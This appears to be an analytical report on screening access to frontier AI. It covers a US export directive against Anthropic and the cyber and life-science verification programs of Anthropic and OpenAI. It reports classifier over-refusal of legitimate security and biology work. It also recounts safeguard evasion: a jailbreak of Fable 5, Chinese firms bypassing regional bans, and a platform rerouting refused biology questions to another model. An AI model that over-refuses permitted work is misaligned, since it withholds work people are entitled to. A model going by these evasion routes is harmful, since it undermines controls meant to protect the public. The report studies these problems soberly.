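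This looks more like individual assessment than the directive did, since officials considered customers by name. But the government published no criteria, so it is hard to know whether officials examined a customer's purpose and safeguards or just recognised the company. A rejected customer could not find out why or correct a mistake. Everyone OpenAI did not put forward was refused as a class. Representative Lori Trahan, a Democrat who has co-written a bill to regulate AI, complained of "appointees in Washington deciding who's in and who's out."

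The restriction lasted about two weeks, until OpenAI began the public release on 9 July after the administration approved it (Quartz, 2026). In early August the administration reportedly finished its voluntary framework but declined to publish it, according to the Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*. The think tank, a critic of the administration, argues that a company can hardly refuse to take part after what happened to Anthropic.

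### The legal basis and the lawsuit

Lutnick used what export lawyers call an "is-informed" letter, a private notice that a company needs a licence for certain exports. The Commerce Department has often sent such letters to makers of chips and chip-making equipment about particular buyers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes the breadth of this letter as new, since it covered foreign nationals anywhere in the world.

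Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) describes the two powers cited in the letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies that are essential to national security. The export regulations allow a licence requirement where there is an unacceptable risk that an item will reach military intelligence users in countries of concern, such as China and Russia.

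The most serious doubt is whether Anthropic was exporting anything. When someone in Toronto asks Fable 5 a question, the model stays on Anthropic's servers and only the answer crosses the border. The Commerce Department advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of software is not an export if the user receives no technology or source code. Those advisory opinions were still on its website in June 2026. Congress was also considering a bill to give the department power over remote access, which suggests that the department did not already have it.

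Mayer Brown also questions whether a model counts as "technology" under the Act. The term covers information needed to develop, produce or use another item, and Lutnick did not identify that item. Earlier rules dealt with model weights, the files that contain a trained model, rather than the model as a service.

The rule on military intelligence applies only to particular countries, but Lutnick's order covered even a nurse in Norway. Mayer Brown accepts that the models' reported abilities gave the department a factual basis for worrying about foreign intelligence services, but it finds no precedent for using that worry to require a licence for every foreign person. Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a legal research group, told Herrera and Nolan that the letter was "on very shaky legal ground." He also raised a constitutional problem, since American courts have treated published computer code as protected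 speech.

Legion, an American company that makes software for lawyers, sued the US government in federal court in Washington on 23 June. Some of its developers are Canadians who work from Canada. Legion called the harm from losing Fable 5 "immediate, irreparable and existential", according to The Star's *Anthropic customer sues US over losing access to Fable AI model* (2026), and asked the court to cancel the directive, arguing in part that it exceeded the department's powers.

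Legion dropped the suit once access returned, according to Spencer Fane's *Diana Lyn Curtis Shutzer Comments on AI Export Controls in Law360*. The case therefore did not settle whether the directive was lawful, and the government could try the same thing again.

### The arguments for and against the directive

Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reports that officials feared military intelligence services in China, Russia or elsewhere would use the models. They had some grounds for this fear, since Anthropic had called Mythos too dangerous for general release, Fable 5 shared its underlying model with Mythos 5, and Amazon had got past some of the safeguards within days. Albergotti's *White House’s export limits on Anthropic linked to concerns about Chinese access* (2026) cites one unnamed source who said the White House also suspected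 that a China-linked group had already used Mythos. Anthropic responded that officials had not raised this in their talks about the jailbreak and the export controls.

The government also argued that it had to act fast and had tried persuasion first. A senior official told Politico that the controls were "a last resort after begging them for hours to work with us", as quoted in IAPP's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic*. David Sacks, an adviser to the president, alleged that Anthropic's chief executive had refused to fix the jailbreak. A source at Anthropic, however, told Axios that the government called at one o'clock, allowed 90 minutes to take the models down and gave no details of the threat. A blanket order does have an advantage if an attack may be hours away, because reviewing users one by one would take far longer.

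Critics replied that other models could do what the jailbreak made possible. When Anthropic tested other models on the flaws in Amazon's report, several weaker ones found them too, including Kimi K2.7 from the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Amazon had also got Fable 5 to write code exploiting one of the flaws, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same, even its own small Claude Haiku 4.5. If these results are right, anything a Chinese intelligence officer could have gained from this jailbreak was already available in China.

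Anthropic had an obvious interest in that result, but outside experts agreed with it. Katie Moussouris, who runs Luta Security, read the report and told Axios that the researchers had asked the kind of questions defenders normally ask. Alex Stamos, a former security chief at Facebook, reviewed an analysis of Amazon's work and found no risk that other public models didn't also pose, according to ABC News' *OpenAI limits its latest ChatGPT product to Trump-approved customers during cybersecurity review* (2026).

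These findings only partly answer the government, because they concern only the flaws that Amazon happened to find. A better version of the same trick might have unlocked more. Anthropic replies that it sets its filters to block many probably harmless requests as a safety margin, and that Amazon unlocked only requests within that margin. S&P Global reported that Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, later told Congress that the decision rested on "our evaluation of the risks", not on a phone call from Amazon. He said the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the government's own testing body, does such assessments. By Anthropic's account, the center's researchers considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong, which is hard to reconcile with an emergency.

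The shutdown also took the models away from people using them for defence. Stamos organised an open letter asking the government to reverse the order, and nearly 150 security leaders had signed it by 16 June, according to Axios' *Trump's Anthropic crackdown rattles cyber defenders* (2026). The signatories accepted that the Mythos models were "quite good" at finding and exploiting flaws but "not uniquely good", as quoted by SecurityWeek. If defenders have equally good alternatives, they lose less when one model disappears. But attackers could switch just as easily, which is still a fair objection to the order.

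The evidence that the ban drove customers to Chinese models, as some critics expected, is weak. Fortune (2026) noted that Chinese companies had the four most popular models on OpenRouter, a service that provides access to many AI models, but its figures covered the week the ban began, so they mostly reflect what customers already preferred.

A nationality rule was a poor response to a jailbreak, which works the same way for everyone. If Anthropic had been able to apply the order as written, an American criminal would have kept Fable 5 and a British hospital's security team would have lost it. The rule fits the fear of foreign intelligence services better, but those services are among the users best able to borrow an American's account. The government also already had a narrower remedy for a suspicious customer such as SK Telecom.

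### Proving who belongs to the group

Companies can evade a categorical restriction when the developer has no good way to test who belongs to the category, as Anthropic's experience with Chinese companies shows. By the summer of 2026, the Financial Times had found several of them still using Claude, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*. Ant Financial gave employees accounts linked to its Singapore entity, a loophole that the ownership rule was supposed to close. Others used foreign subsidiaries to reach Claude through Microsoft's cloud. ByteDance reimbursed personal subscriptions for engineers, who hid their locations with virtual private networks. These workarounds broke Anthropic's terms but reportedly did not break American or Chinese law.

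A rule about ownership is especially hard to apply to the ByteDance method, because the credit card and account belong to an individual engineer, who has no shareholders to check.

Anthropic has tried to infer from indirect signs whether a user belongs to a restricted group. It checks the time zone on the user's computer and targets "transfer stations", services that relay requests through accounts overseas. A time zone is weak evidence because anyone can change the setting, and an American visiting Shanghai may have the same one as a resident. Anthropic also put hidden code in Claude Code, its programming tool, that could flag users who were in China or had links to a Chinese lab. According to The Decoder's *Claude Code's complicated China problem*, an employee described this as an experiment from March against account abuse and distillation, and said stronger safeguards had since replaced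 it. After reports of the code, Alibaba banned its staff from using the tool, although Anthropic's terms already prohibited them from using it.

Anthropic has moved towards checking individuals and now asks some customers for a government photo ID and a picture of themselves. The Information spoke to the co-founder of a Beijing startup who lost access to Claude Code in the week after the policy appeared, though he did not know whether the policy was the cause. He switched to OpenAI's Codex. OpenAI also excludes customers in China but did not require ID. If only one company checks documents to enforce an exclusion, the main effect will be to move people to its competitor.

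Even a genuine ID proves only some kinds of membership. It can show that someone is Chinese, but Anthropic's rule is about the company, and an ID can't show that ByteDance pays for the subscription. Under Lutnick's order, an ID would have shown citizenship but not necessarily residence. The exemption of 26 June was much easier to apply because it covered the foreign employees of every listed organisation, so nobody had to sort staff by nationality. The organisation only had to know who worked there, which employers generally do.

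A group rule can still require a company to check people one at a time, though part of its appeal is that it seems to avoid that work. To enforce the June directive without shutting out Americans, Anthropic would have needed documents from each of its hundreds of millions of users before the letter arrived. Collecting them would have been the first step of an individual assessment, but the company still would not have known what any user intended to do.

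## How do AI companies screen people for cybersecurity capabilities?

On the night of 12 June, Anthropic did not know who its customers were. Many countries require banks to identify theirs through know-your-customer (KYC) checks, because criminals use accounts to launder money and finance terrorism. Researchers and officials tried to apply the idea to cloud computing before AI companies adopted such checks for security work.

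### Know-your-customer rules for the cloud

In October 2022 the United States restricted exports of advanced AI chips to China. Chinese companies could still rent the same chips from American cloud providers, and a bill introduced in Congress in July 2023 would have prohibited this. Janet Egan and Lennart Heim argued against a blanket ban in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, because they thought it would take business from American providers and push China to rely on its own technology. They wanted cloud providers to identify customers who rent very large amounts of computing power and report high-risk ones to the government. Providers would refuse service only to companies the government had singled out.

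Egan and Heim pointed out that narrow rules work better for renting out computing power than for selling chips. A seller can't take back an exported chip, but a cloud provider can see how much computing power each customer uses and cut the customer off at any time. A company that offers an AI model over the internet can also monitor customers' use and cut them off, so mistakenly approving a customer does less lasting harm than mistakenly exporting a chip.

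The government was already working on such rules, as *Know-Your-Customer Is Coming for the Cloud* (Allison and Triolo, 2024) describes. In January 2021, after hackers linked to Russia broke into government networks, President Trump ordered the Commerce Department to make cloud companies verify their foreign customers. The work stalled when the industry objected. In January 2024 the department published a draft that went further. Cloud companies would have to collect customers' names, addresses, payment details and IP addresses, find out who ultimately owned each account, and report any foreign customer who trained a large AI model. The department hoped to issue final rules by the end of that year.

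Allison and Triolo noticed a weakness in the draft. A cloud company can see how much computing power a customer uses, but it would probably have to ask the customer about past security breaches and its model testing. The draft also covered only people who train AI models, not someone who opens an account and asks a finished model for an exploit. AI companies have set up their own checks for those users.

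### What an ordinary account can do

By default, a Claude user can get help fixing security flaws but not exploiting them. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains how this works for Opus 5.5, one of its strongest general models. Classifiers check every request and everything the model reads, such as files, search results and saved memory. If the cyber classifier flags something, an older and weaker model, Opus 4.8, answers instead and the user sees a notice. Opus 4.8 has its own filters and may refuse the request.

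The classifier looks for offensive work such as writing exploits, penetration testing and scanning binaries for flaws. Binaries are compiled programs, which people can't easily read. Users may still scan source code, the form that programmers write. Anthropic doesn't explain this distinction, but it makes some sense because a company has the source code of its own software, while an outsider often has only the binary. The distinction is less useful for open-source software, whose source code anyone can read.

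Fable 5 was stricter when it came out in June. Dianne Penn of Anthropic gave the example of a college student who asks for help finding vulnerabilities in a software package. Fable 5 would refuse and pass the request to Opus 4.8, according to Dawn's *Anthropic rolls out public version of Mythos without cybersecurity capability*.

### What is known about false refusals

Anthropic has not published a false refusal rate for its cyber classifier. The closest figure comes from its statement, quoted in Boing Boing's *Anthropic's most powerful model comes with a kill switch aimed at you*, that Fable 5 would reroute users in "less than 5% of sessions". The figure covers biology, chemistry and other subjects as well as cybersecurity, and it includes requests the filter was right to stop. It is also an average over all users, most of whom presumably never ask about exploits, so a professional tester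 could trigger the filter every day without changing the figure much.

Anthropic's billing rules suggest that its cyber classifier has a higher false positive rate than its classifiers for biology, the development of advanced AI models, and distillation. When a classifier blocks a request before the model has started to answer, Anthropic charges for it if the subject was one of those three. It chose them because their false positive rates, by its own measurements, were the lowest as of September 2026. It doesn't charge for cyber requests blocked at that stage. It's impossible to say how much higher the cyber classifier's rate is.

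In *Anthropic Cyber Verification Program* (van de Meer, 2026), a German security researcher describes one of these mistakes, in which the filter interrupted a programming session even though he had not planned anything offensive. He had hit the same filter several times while tracking down a bug in the FreeBSD operating system. He suspects that the classifier reacted to something the model had read rather than to what he typed. According to the notice on his screen, the safeguards "can sometimes flag non-cybersecurity work". He still supports the filter and wrote that he would have worried more if it did not exist.

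A case from November is harder to defend. In *Claudes Cyber-Schutz bremst Security-Arbeit*, Cornelißen (2026) describes a developer who asked Claude Code to look for simple security flaws in his own project. It found one that he could fix with a single line, but then the cyber safeguards stopped the work and referred him to the verification program. He finished the job with GLM 5.3, an open-weight model. Anthropic's usage policy expressly permits people to test their own systems, and according to its help pages, reviewing code doesn't require verification. The problem, as Cornelißen points out, is that a filter can't determine who owns the project.

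These cases, like Helton's, come from people annoyed or interested enough to write about them, so they can't show how common false refusals are. The post about the November case received more than 500 points on Hacker News, a forum for programmers, which suggests that many readers at least recognised the problem. Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* calls it "a major challenge" to make cyber safeguards that are both strong and precise enough.

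Anthropic can also avoid some false refusals without checking anyone's identity, by limiting what the user receives. Since August 2026, business customers have been able to use a product called Claude Security to scan their code with the powerful Mythos 5 model. They get a list of flaws and suggested fixes, but can't give the model their own instructions. Anthropic's *Bringing the cybersecurity capabilities of Claude Mythos 5 to more defenders* (2026) argues that the worst risks arise when a user can talk to the model directly and steer it towards harm. The scans should help a hospital that wants to patch its software, but they are less useful to a penetration tester, who needs the exploit itself.

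### An application to the Cyber Verification Program

On 6 October 2026, Anthropic combined Project Glasswing and its single level of access for vetted security teams into one program with three access tiers.

| | Defense Access | Red Team Access | Specialized Access |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical work | Responding to attacks, analysing malware, confirming that a flaw is real | Authorised penetration testing, writing exploits and attack tools | Authorised attacks on power grids, flight systems or bank transfer systems |
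| Who may apply | Organisations and individuals | Organisations only | Organisations only |
| Approved users | No default limit | Up to 75 | Up to 25 |
| Target for a decision | Two days | Two weeks | None |

A hypothetical firm of six penetration testers, whose clients pay it to break into their networks, would need Red Team Access. Defense Access would let the firm confirm that a flaw exists but not write the code to exploit it.

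The firm first needs an eligible account, because Anthropic accepts Red Team applications only from customers who are on its Enterprise plan or who connect their own software to Claude. A firm on the cheaper Team plan can get at most Defense Access, whatever its qualifications. One of the firm's administrators applies for everyone, shows an original photo ID and gives the firm's registration details. Approval covers only that account, so the ordinary filters still apply when a tester logs in to a private one.

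The next requirement is evidence of past work, and the bar isn't very high. An established firm needs only one item from a short list, such as a recognised testing accreditation, full membership of an international association of incident response teams, or a single recent credit in the public catalogue of software vulnerabilities for finding a flaw.

If the firm has none of these, it must be at least a year old, describe its testing services publicly, employ at least two testers with certificates in offensive security, and produce a client reference, test report or contract from the past twelve months. A firm that relies on one brilliant tester without certificates would fail. Anthropic says that meeting the conditions doesn't guarantee approval.

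Anthropic has different requirements for a bank with its own team of testers. The bank has to prove that it takes security seriously, for example with a current security certificate or a record of at least a year of paying outsiders who report flaws. It also has to name the team's leader and confirm that someone with authority over the systems approves each test in advance. That approval distinguishes a tester from a thief more directly than any certificate does, but Anthropic asks only for the bank's confirmation of it.

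The firm must then attest to its own security. Its staff need company accounts, company-controlled devices and a login method that resists phishing (fake websites that trick people into giving up their passwords). At least every seven days, the firm must replace the digital keys that connect its software to Claude. It must also restrict outgoing network connections and run background checks on staff. For Specialized Access, Anthropic also requires malware protection on every device and a single company login. Defense Access has had lighter requirements, but from 15 December 2026 its members must also use phishing-resistant logins and stop using long-lived keys.

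Anthropic aims to decide on Red Team applications within two weeks, but high demand is making reviews take longer. A firm can't edit or withdraw its application while it waits. If Anthropic refuses, the firm can reapply after seven days, which Anthropic recommends if something has changed or the firm has better evidence. This rule helps honest firms that sent the wrong document, but it also gives dishonest ones a chance to return with a more convincing story.

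### After approval

Approval for Red Team Access by default covers only work on the firm's own systems. The six testers work on clients' systems, so they need a second approval for what Anthropic calls a managed service, which takes about another week. Under this arrangement, only the firm's staff may operate Claude, and clients may receive only finished work that the staff have reviewed. As with Claude Security, the reasoning is that a client who never talks to the model can't steer it. Anthropic can remove the firm from the program if it serves clients without this approval.

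An administrator then turns on access for particular people. The firm may add only members of the team it named in its application, and every administrator of the account counts towards the limit of 75. If a larger firm goes over the limit, all its teams that use Claude through the developer console lose access until the firm is back within it.

The firm also has to let Anthropic keep its data, so that Anthropic can look for misuse. This is awkward for security work, because the records of a successful test describe how to break into a client's network. Cornelißen advises companies to involve their privacy and security officers before they agree to retention. Organisations that already have an exemption for Anthropic's strongest models can use the program for internal work without retention. Anthropic is also preparing a system that would let eligible customers store the data in cloud space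 they control. Most customers who use Claude through Amazon's Bedrock service can't join yet, because Bedrock doesn't support human review of the conversations that Anthropic's monitoring flags.

Some uses remain forbidden in every tier, including extortion, denial-of-service attacks, mass destruction of data or devices, damage in the physical world, election interference, and any request in which the user states a malicious purpose. A member of the Specialized tier may therefore test a power station's controls but not damage its turbines. The ban on stated malicious purposes will mainly catch careless people, since malicious users have no reason to reveal their intentions.

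Verification reduces false refusals but doesn't eliminate them. Anthropic warns approved users that its classifiers, which it is still refining, may block work their tier allows.

### The Specialized tier and the single researcher

Anthropic vets each member of the program's top tier, Specialized, together with the US government, according to Claims Journal's *Anthropic Opens Its Most Powerful AI Models to More Security Teams* (2026). Applicants must show that they have permission to test critical systems and must list the tasks they can't do with Red Team Access. Anthropic expects Defense Access to be enough for most power grid operators, so running a grid doesn't by itself qualify an applicant. Existing Glasswing members move into the Specialized tier without a new review for current models.

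Individuals go through a much simpler process but can reach only the lowest tier. Van de Meer applied in September, when there was still only one tier. He showed his ID, answered a few questions about his work and linked to his blog and public profiles, and Anthropic's safeguards team reviewed the application. His blog goes back to 2003, and a younger researcher with the same skills might have had little to link to.

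### How OpenAI's Daybreak differs

OpenAI's program was called Trusted Access for Cyber before it became part of Daybreak. TechRadar's *OpenAI extends 'Daybreak' security project and reveals new cyber model* reported that OpenAI introduced two tiers in August 2026. Daybreak Blue covers roughly the same defensive work as Anthropic's Defense Access. Daybreak Red is for advanced security assessments and vulnerability research, and individuals can't apply for it.

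For individuals, the most unusual requirement is a physical security key. A passkey replaces a password with a cryptographic secret, which many people keep on a phone or in a password manager. For Daybreak, OpenAI requires the secret to be on a separate device that nobody can copy it from, such as a USB stick, and doesn't accept passkeys kept on phones or in password managers. The user also needs a second secure way to log in and a paid plan. OpenAI originally set a deadline of 1 September for existing members, according to Biometric Update's *OpenAI requires hardware-backed passkeys for trusted cyber access*, but OpenAI's help page now gives 1 October.

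The security key protects against a thief who steals an honest researcher's login, but not against a dishonest researcher, who can buy one as easily as anybody else. To screen out dishonest applicants, OpenAI relies on other checks, including a government ID, which the company Persona verifies, and signals such as the condition of the applicant's device. Members who switch off the extra account security can lose access and then have to prove their identity again.

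Individuals have fewer options after a refusal from OpenAI than after one from Anthropic. They can try again only if OpenAI's verification page offers another attempt, and its support staff can't overturn the decision or explain which checks led to it. OpenAI also found a technical fault in its verification process, removed access from the individual Blue accounts involved and apologised for the disruption. Those users had to apply again under the current requirements, with no guarantee of regaining access.

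Anthropic offers much the same models in every tier but varies what members may do with them. OpenAI also varies the models, and members need a higher tier to have the same restrictions relaxed on a newer model.

| OpenAI model | With Daybreak Blue | With Daybreak Red |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5, GPT-5.6 Sol, GPT-6 Luna, GPT-6 Sol | Fewer refusals | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Astra, GPT-6.1 Sol, GPT-6.1 Terra | Ordinary filters, unless the user's organisation has Red | Fewer refusals |
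| GPT-6.2 Astra, GPT-6.2 Sol | Ordinary filters | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-5.6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals |
| GPT-6 Cyber | No access | Fewer refusals, after a separate approval |

A freelance researcher with Blue therefore gets no relief on any model newer than GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna. Approval becomes less useful with each new release, even if the researcher has done nothing to lose OpenAI's trust. A plausible reason is that a stronger model could do more damage in the wrong hands, so OpenAI wants an organisation's safeguards around it. OpenAI says it is working on extending the relief to GPT-6 Astra for Blue members. Anthropic, by contrast, gave individuals in its lowest tier access to its Mythos models in October.

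The strictest rules apply to GPT-6 Cyber, a specialised model that OpenAI introduced on 5 November in *GPT‑6 Cyber*. Even an organisation with Daybreak Red needs separate approval to use it. The organisation also has to give OpenAI a list of the internet addresses its staff will connect from, so that a stolen password is of little use from any other address.

OpenAI's rules on testing for clients are less strict. Members may test any system whose owner has explicitly authorised it, but they may not pass their access on to customers. Our six testers would not have to wait for a second approval. OpenAI also handles data retention differently. Daybreak doesn't exempt anyone from retention, but OpenAI has a separate arrangement for customers whose data it does not keep, and this covers even GPT-6 Cyber.

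### Individual judgments and category rules in the same program

Both programs count as individual assessment, but they first apply several category rules that no evidence about an applicant can override. Neither company accepts individuals for its higher tiers, and OpenAI also excludes people under 18 and some regions.

Anthropic has other rules that count against an applicant without automatically ruling it out. In an October version of its help page, Anthropic said it considers the legal environment an organisation works in and the risk that somebody could compel it to hand over its access. The ownership rule for Chinese companies rests on the same argument, but here it is only one factor among several. Anthropic is also more cautious with organisations that mainly serve military, intelligence or police customers, because they may pass the capabilities on. It may also turn away organisations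 whose main business isn't cyber defence, since it built the program for that purpose.

The lists of evidence fall between a category rule and a judgment. The requirement for two certified testers is applied to facts about one firm, but it treats all firms with the same facts alike, much as the American donor questionnaire does with donors. One advantage of such lists is that applicants know in advance what to bring. Reviewers still have to judge whether a description of the work is believable, or whether a redacted report shows real experience. OpenAI leaves more room for judgment because it names the factors it weighs but doesn't say how much each counts. Axios' *Anthropic and OpenAI are now cybersecurity's kingmakers* (2026) describes the result as a new centre of power, in which AI companies help decide which defenders get the best tools.

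When an organisation applies, Anthropic assesses individuals only to a limited extent. It examines the firm and the person who applies for it, but largely leaves the other staff to the employer. On a Team plan, Defense Access applies to every user, so the firm's bookkeeper gets the same looser filters as its head of security. Like Lutnick's exemption in June, this is partly a test of the employer. The higher tiers screen staff more closely by requiring background checks and a named team. The limits of 75 and 25 users reduce the number of people who could misuse the access and the number of logins a thief could steal, though they don't help identify which employees are dangerous.

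The ordinary filters may also become more individual. Anthropic is working on classifiers that take account of "a range of account trust signals", but does not say what these are. If this succeeds, two unverified users could type the same request and get different answers. Both would have been individually assessed without applying, and perhaps without knowing it.

### The missing numbers

The companies' program pages don't say how many people applied, were approved or were refused, or how many approved users later misused their access. Anthropic says high demand is slowing its Red Team reviews, but gives no figures. OpenAI has not said how many people lost access because of its verification fault.

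Anthropic does publish figures on the benefits of access. Glasswing partners found at least 129,000 verified vulnerabilities between April and July 2026, according to Claims Journal, and Anthropic's own scans of open-source software found 5,500 more by October. More than 33,000 of the flaws have so far been rated critical or high severity. Anthropic thinks the true effect is at least five times larger, because it surveyed only some of its partners. These figures are good reasons to give defenders access, but they don't measure how well Anthropic screens unknown firms that apply through a website, because it picked the Glasswing partners for the importance of their software.

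To calculate specificity, somebody would have to count the refusals and find out how many of the refused applicants were harmless, for example by reviewing a sample of them again. Sensitivity is harder to measure, because a careful thief who got through may never be discovered. Blood services can at least test the blood of the donors they accept. Before Health Canada approved individual questions, it had estimates of the HIV risk per donation under both the old rule and the new one.

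## How could access to dangerous biology capabilities be screened?

An AI company can verify less about a biologist's purpose than about a penetration tester's. A bank that hires a tester owns the network and can confirm the arrangement. No one can do the same for a biologist who wants to study how a virus becomes more dangerous, because nobody owns the virus. The closest equivalent is approval from a biosafety committee, which usually belongs to the biologist's own institution.

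### Why biology is harder

Feldman and colleagues point out that most designs from biological AI tools have no practical effect until they are tested in a laboratory, which requires an employer or a formal collaboration. The people best able to do harm with an AI model's advice about pathogens therefore tend to be trained scientists with jobs and publications, unlike talented hackers, who may have no qualifications and need only a laptop. Checking credentials in biology will stop many amateurs, but it will approve most of the people who could make something dangerous.

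Some of those people may not know what their work is for. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) gives the example of Biopreparat, a Soviet biological weapons program that employed thousands of researchers, most of whom believed they were doing basic or defensive research. Such a scientist could answer every question about purpose honestly and still be helping to build a weapon, just as a blood donor can be honestly mistaken about a partner's fidelity.

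Credentials are more useful if the main danger comes from novices, and many experts think it does. *How AI makes biological research more dangerous* (Bettelheim and Owens, 2026) describes an Institute for Security and Technology survey of more than 100 national security experts, who named the lower barrier for less-skilled actors and states as AI's chief threat. Anthropic designed its earlier biology filters with novices in mind because its 2025 models were too weak to give experts much help with dangerous research, but it no longer offers that assurance about its current models.

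The text of a request is also harder to judge. Feldman and colleagues explain that software can compare a new design with known pathogens but cannot reliably predict whether an unfamiliar one would be harmful. Biologists have no test for a new virus or toxin that is as quick and safe as running a suspicious program on an isolated computer to see what it does.

### The block on professional biology

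Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 with nearly all biology blocked, and explained why in August. The model could outperform experts on some highly complex biological tasks, and Anthropic's tests suggested it could give a malicious user abilities not available anywhere else. Anthropic also cited the 2026 threat assessment in which US intelligence agencies wrote that several states probably maintain offensive biological and chemical weapons programs. Waiting for a more precise filter would have delayed the release by weeks or months, even for people who never ask about biology.

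Anthropic trains the filter on a list of written rules. In August, it narrowed the filter by rewriting the rules to describe exempt, harmless uses in more detail, consulting experts and retraining the system. In its tests, the new filter sent about 85 percent fewer biology requests to a weaker model. The change mainly helps patients, students and clinicians. According to Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, a large share of dual-use questions, including those about drug design, still go to the weaker model, so the company does not recommend Fable for professional biology.

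Anthropic lists this filter among those with its lowest false positive rates, but it counts a false positive only when the filter blocks something outside its intended scope. Dual-use research is inside that scope, so blocking a vaccine designer who does such research wouldn't count as a false positive. The filter could therefore have a low false positive rate and still often block legitimate scientists.

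### Five cases of working scientists

In September, Anthropic described five cases in which scientists had used Claude for research that could support biological weapons development. The scientists were in regions Anthropic does not serve, and they or their suppliers had bypassed its regional blocks.

| Case | Research | How the scientist reached Claude | Effect of the biology filter |
|---|---|---|---|
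| 1 | Altering the chikungunya virus | A research platform that disguised where its users were | Blocked the original requests |
| 2 | How bird flu adapts to mammals | A rented American server and an anonymous email address | Kept the work on Anthropic's weakest models |
| 3 | How the smallpox family of viruses evades immunity | A reseller with more than a dozen customers | None |
| 4 | Animal venoms, for new painkillers and other drugs | Evasion of the regional block | Little |
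| 5 | Redesigning toxins | Evasion of the regional block | Little |

The first case began in May 2026, when the filter blocked a request for help with a grant application for gain-of-function research, which gives an organism new or enhanced properties. The application suggested that the researchers were civilians, but the work was to take place at a military institute. This combination led Anthropic to investigate further.

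Anthropic found a platform that served dozens of life scientists, many of them virologists with links to civilian or military institutions. The platform sent their traffic through American servers and used a service that keeps no records of conversations. Its developers treated Claude's refusals as a customer service problem, so they had the platform send refused questions to another company's model. Anthropic banned the accounts and shared its findings with other AI companies and the authorities. The operator returned within days and was using subscriptions under new identities within weeks.

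In the second case, a researcher exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Anthropic judged that its weak models had mostly given clerical help with data analysis and study design. It traced the third account through logins that shared infrastructure with a group of accounts it had already banned. One of that reseller's customers had used Opus 5 to draft an entire grant application in about an hour. The filter allowed this because the stated aim was to weaken the virus, although the same knowledge would help someone trying to strengthen one. Opus 5 also answers when Fable 5 blocks a biology question, so users still have a capable research assistant, though Opus 5 has its own filters.

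The filter did little to stop the last two projects because Anthropic had built it to keep novices away from known weapons, and these researchers were working on new compounds. None of the five cases involved Fable, whose broader filter covers toxicology and molecular design and would probably have stopped much of the work on venoms and toxins. It would also have stopped an honest search for a painkiller, which the venom project may have been. Anthropic concluded that in such technical areas "a classifier cannot simultaneously enable benefit and prevent harm."

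### Why intent stayed uncertain

Anthropic did not claim that any of the five scientists meant harm. It withheld their names, institutions and countries, partly because it was unsure of their aims, according to The New York Times' *Anthropic says it blocked possible efforts to build biological weapons*.

Gounder (2026), in *Anthropic report*, asked Gregory Koblentz, a biodefence scholar at George Mason University, about the cases. He pointed out that all the pathogens already threaten public health in some part of the world, so studying them is not suspicious in itself. Working for a military does not show that a researcher intends harm either, since the American military also funds research on diseases that might affect its troops.

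Hiding one's location to evade Anthropic's controls is weak evidence of what the research is for, because the company's regional rule leaves even a harmless virologist in an excluded country no honest way to use Claude. Koblentz accepted that secrecy can be a sign of a weapons program, but he thought the scientists might simply have wanted the best tools for their research and careers. Another expert, whom Gounder does not name, also found the cases compatible with legitimate researchers who wanted the same help as their American and European colleagues.

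Koblentz would judge whether research belongs to a weapons program by looking at the scientist's publications and interests, the institution and its affiliations, the funding, and other evidence that the country has such a program. Only the publications and interests are mainly about the individual. The rest are about the employer and the state, and a company that reads one user's conversations will usually know little about either.

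Anthropic also searched 30 days of activity linked to what it calls adversarial state institutions and found roughly 35 separate research efforts. As far as it could tell, most were harmless civilian science. Some had notable dual-use potential, though Gounder notes that Anthropic did not say how many. Anthropic had picked these users for their affiliation, so finding mostly harmless work is some evidence against treating affiliation as proof of danger. But 35 projects are few enough for people to review individually, so affiliation may work reasonably well for deciding whose work deserves a closer look.

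Anthropic concluded from the five cases that the only safe way to offer the most advanced biological capabilities is through vetted access. The cases are good evidence that filters are not enough, but much weaker evidence that vetting would work, because the people involved were working scientists, at least some at credible institutions, who might have passed vetting.

### Anthropic's program for life scientists

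Anthropic had already started to build such a program. On 27 August 2026 it announced that it was working with the US government on access for life science professionals and had enrolled the first participants. It has since introduced the Life Sciences Verification Program, which loosens the biology filters on several Claude models for approved professionals. By November they could apply for Mythos 5.2, its most capable model for biology, according to Anthropic's *Claude Mythos 5.2*. Mythos 5.2 and the public Fable 5.2 are the same underlying model, so approval mostly lifts restrictions on abilities the public model already has.

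By default, users of Mythos must let Anthropic keep their data for 30 days to monitor for misuse. Some members of the cybersecurity program may keep an existing exemption, but Anthropic has not announced one for life scientists. The first of the five cases is a good reason for this strictness, because the platform had used a service without data retention to hide what its customers were doing.

Anthropic has a much lighter check for scientists who want cheap access to its ordinary models. The head of a laboratory at a university or non-profit institute proves that they hold that position and can then add the laboratory's other researchers. Anthropic saves work by relying on the head's judgment about them. Biologists on this plan can use only the Opus models, so a screening mistake would matter less than with Mythos.

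How strict a program should be depends on how dangerous the model is, but outsiders have little evidence for judging that. *Review of the CB risk determination*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, objects that Anthropic let third parties review Mythos 5.1 for other risks, such as dangerous autonomy, but disclosed no outside assessment of its chemical and biological risks. It also argues that Anthropic's own assessment relied largely on subjective evidence.

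### OpenAI's two levels of biology access

OpenAI divides its biology access by model, and the lower tier covers its mainline models. *Request Trusted Access for Biology Research* sets out the conditions for entering that tier. Only organisations can apply, whereas in cybersecurity OpenAI lets individuals into its lower tier. The person who fills in the form must have a verifiable identity and affiliation, and the authority to act for the organisation. The research purpose must fit the institution's mission, and the applicant must be willing to supply further documents before and after approval.

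Approval covers only the activities in the application, which can range from vaccine development to supervised teaching. If a university hospital gets access for cancer research and one of its groups later starts work on a virus, the hospital must tell OpenAI about the change. Failing to do so is a material breach of contract.

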